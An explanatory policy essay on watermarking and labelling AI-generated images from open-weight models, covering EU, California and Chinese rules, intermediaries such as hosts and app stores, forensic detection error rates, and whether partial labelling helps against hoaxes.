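Freshfields reports that the final Code of June 2026 softened the requirements for marking at the level of the model. The research on durability gives one good reason for this, since no method published by then could make a mark survive whatever users did to a model. But the softer text also reduced the pressure on developers to use the methods that exist, and even an imperfect mark survives quantization, which many people use to run these models at home.

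The AI Act's marking duty applies to AI systems rather than models, as Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains. A model is the set of weights, while a system is something a person can use, such as an app with a text box for requests. There is no general exemption for open source. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* reports that the European Commission's final guidelines keep open-source systems under Article 50 but distinguish them from open-source components, such as models. The table applies this distinction to some common cases. The last row is an inference from the Act's focus on companies and professional use.

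| Case | Duty to mark under Article 50(2) |
|---|---|
| A lab publishes only the weights | Probably none |
| A developer publishes a complete, ready-to-use generator as open source | Yes |
| A start-up builds a photo app on someone else's open model | Yes, for the start-up |
| Hugging Face provides a page where visitors can try a developer's model | Unclear who is responsible |
| A hobbyist runs downloaded weights at home for private use | Probably none |

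Hugging Face is hard to classify because, as *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* notes, the company provides the page but does not control the model. It could count as the provider, the deployer or both.

The start-up may rely on the model developer's built-in mark, but it must still show that the mark complies with the law. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* concludes that such companies need warranties and evidence from the developer. People who publish free models usually offer neither. If the start-up fine-tunes the model on 5,000 wedding photographs to get a particular look, the built-in mark may fade, and the start-up would then be supplying unmarked pictures. Cost alone doesn't exempt it, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

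However, the start-up can easily solve this by running the model on its own servers and adding a watermark to each finished picture. Its customers can't switch the watermark off. A separate marking step is weak only when the user controls the program. EU law therefore works reasonably well for open models that businesses offer as a service, but hardly at all when people run the same models on home computers.

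China's labelling measures have a similar limit. They place the main duty on services, so it probably doesn't cover a person who privately runs a downloaded model. But their ban on maliciously removing labels and their rules for platforms apply no matter who published the model.

California's rule on revoking licences is also weaker for a downloaded model, because revoking the licence makes further use unlawful but doesn't delete the file.

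### Hosts, app stores, cloud services and payment firms

If developers don't mark their models and users can't be relied on to do so, lawmakers can turn to the companies in between. Most people get an open model through one of these companies. They download it from a host such as Hugging Face, get an app that contains it, or rent a computer powerful enough to run it.

Hosts are the most promising of these because a few websites distribute very many models. From January 2027, the 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act is due to forbid hosts from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't add the disclosures the Act requires. A host could check each new model by generating 100 pictures with it and running the right detector on them.

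The check would have two problems. The host would need access to every developer's detector, but methods like OpenStamp require the developer to keep part of the detector secret. The check would also flag many honest users. If a user fine-tuned a marked model to write legal German and shared the result, the mark might be too weak to pass. Rejecting the model would rule out a large part of what people use open models for, while accepting it would let anyone who removed the mark on purpose blame fine-tuning. A more lenient rule might require only that the original release carry a mark, which would cover new models from large developers but not altered copies.

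A host also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. They can keep it and share it elsewhere, just as people could keep using old copies of Photoshop that lacked the central banks' software.

App stores can require app makers to mark their apps' output. The makers are identifiable companies that, in Europe, usually have to do this already, so a store's rule mainly adds a faster penalty. A regulator may need months to fine a foreign company, but a store can remove the company's app in a day. Store rules don't affect people who install programs from other sources.

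Cloud companies know who rents their computers but normally not what each customer generates. They could find out only by inspecting customers' work, which would seriously intrude on businesses that process medical or legal data. Customers could also avoid inspection by using their own hardware, at least for smaller models. Cloud companies would do better to act on complaints about particular services than to look for unmarked output themselves.

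Payment firms can put pressure only on people who charge money. They could cut off a website that sells unmarked fake videos of celebrities, but a free model and a hoax posted for political reasons involve no payment. The same limit applies to advertising companies.

All these companies can make unmarked generators less convenient, which matters to casual users, but none can stop someone who already has the model file from using it. They could also overreach: an unmarked picture is usually legal, but a payment firm or host that wanted to avoid trouble might refuse lawful artists and researchers as well.

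### Judging content without a mark

A social media platform can check the pictures uploaded to it, whichever generator made them. It can look for known watermarks and signed metadata, ask the uploader whether the picture is AI-generated, or use forensic detection. A hoaxer can use a generator that adds neither watermarks nor signed metadata and lie about the picture's origin, so the platform has to rely on forensic detection.

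The first draft of the EU Code would have required model providers to supply forensic detectors as an additional line of defence. Bontcheva and colleagues also encouraged signatories to help build a combined detector for all the generative models on the European market. They write that such a detector can either recognise a characteristic signal that a particular generator leaves in its pictures or use a machine-learning model trained on AI-made and authentic pictures.

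Open weights let researchers download the generator and make as many training examples for a detector as they like, without asking the developer or paying for each picture. But users can also fine-tune the generator, and the altered versions may leave different traces in their pictures, so a detector trained on older versions may do badly on newer ones.

There seems to be no agreed error rate for current forensic detectors on pictures from current open models. A developer's own figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also states which generators, what kinds of genuine pictures and how much compression the test used.

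In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, the watermark check found no mark on 765, of which 700 were genuine, 25 were harmless AI pictures and 40 were deceptive AI pictures. Suppose a forensic detector finds 70% of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones (both rates are invented). It would flag 28 of the deceptive pictures, about 18 of the harmless AI pictures and 35 genuine photographs. An editor who investigated these 81 pictures by hand would find more than half of the deceptive pictures that the watermark check had missed.

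A platform couldn't do the same. If users uploaded ten million genuine pictures a day, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would mislabel 500,000 of them. The platform would have to set a much stricter threshold and miss more fakes, or use cautious wording like China's "suspected" label. Forensic detection is therefore a reasonable way for fact-checkers to choose what to examine, but a poor basis for automatic labels.

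Once a fact-checker has exposed a fake, platforms can do better by storing a fingerprint of the picture and labeling every later copy, even if it has been slightly cropped or compressed. This needs no cooperation from the hoaxer or the generator's developer. The label comes too late for the first viewers, but a viral picture reaches most of its audience through reposts.

### Whether partial marking helps

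Supporters of marking can accept that open models leave a gap and still argue that marking is worthwhile. Many people put little effort into their fakes, as the marked pictures of McConnell and Maduro suggest. Marks also help when nobody meant to deceive, such as when an illustration loses its caption and later circulates as a photograph. In these cases, marking the output of the most popular services helps a lot, even if the output of every open model stays unmarked.

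The objection is that labeling some fakes makes the unlabeled ones more convincing, which is called the implied truth effect. Careful hoaxers, who may do the most damage, would benefit from it.

Both sides can be right, and the balance depends on the share of hoaxes that carry a label. Suppose a label reduces the share of viewers who believe a hoax by d percentage points, and the existence of labels raises belief in unlabelled hoaxes by r points. If viewers see labelled and unlabelled hoaxes equally often, labels reduce belief in hoaxes overall only if the labelled share m satisfies

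m > r / (d + r)

For example, if viewers believe 60% of hoaxes without any labelling, and labelling changes this to 40% for labelled hoaxes and 65% for the rest, then d is 20, r is 5, and m must be above 20% for labelling to help. If 40% of hoaxes carry a label, viewers believe 55% of all hoaxes, down from 60%. If only 10% carry one, viewers believe 62.5%, which is worse than with no labelling.

The labelled share won't stay constant, because hoaxers can respond. If unmarked open generators become as easy to use as a chatbot, m could fall below the threshold even while the number of marked pictures keeps rising. Platforms can influence r by telling users that a missing label means only that the platform found no known mark, although this may not remove the effect entirely.

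Fact-checkers could estimate m from fakes they exposed by other means, such as a witness, a mismatched location or the original photograph. They could run every available detector on 500 such fakes and count how many carry a readable mark. This sample wouldn't favour generators that add marks, but it would miss unexposed hoaxes, which are probably less likely to carry one, so the estimate would be too high.
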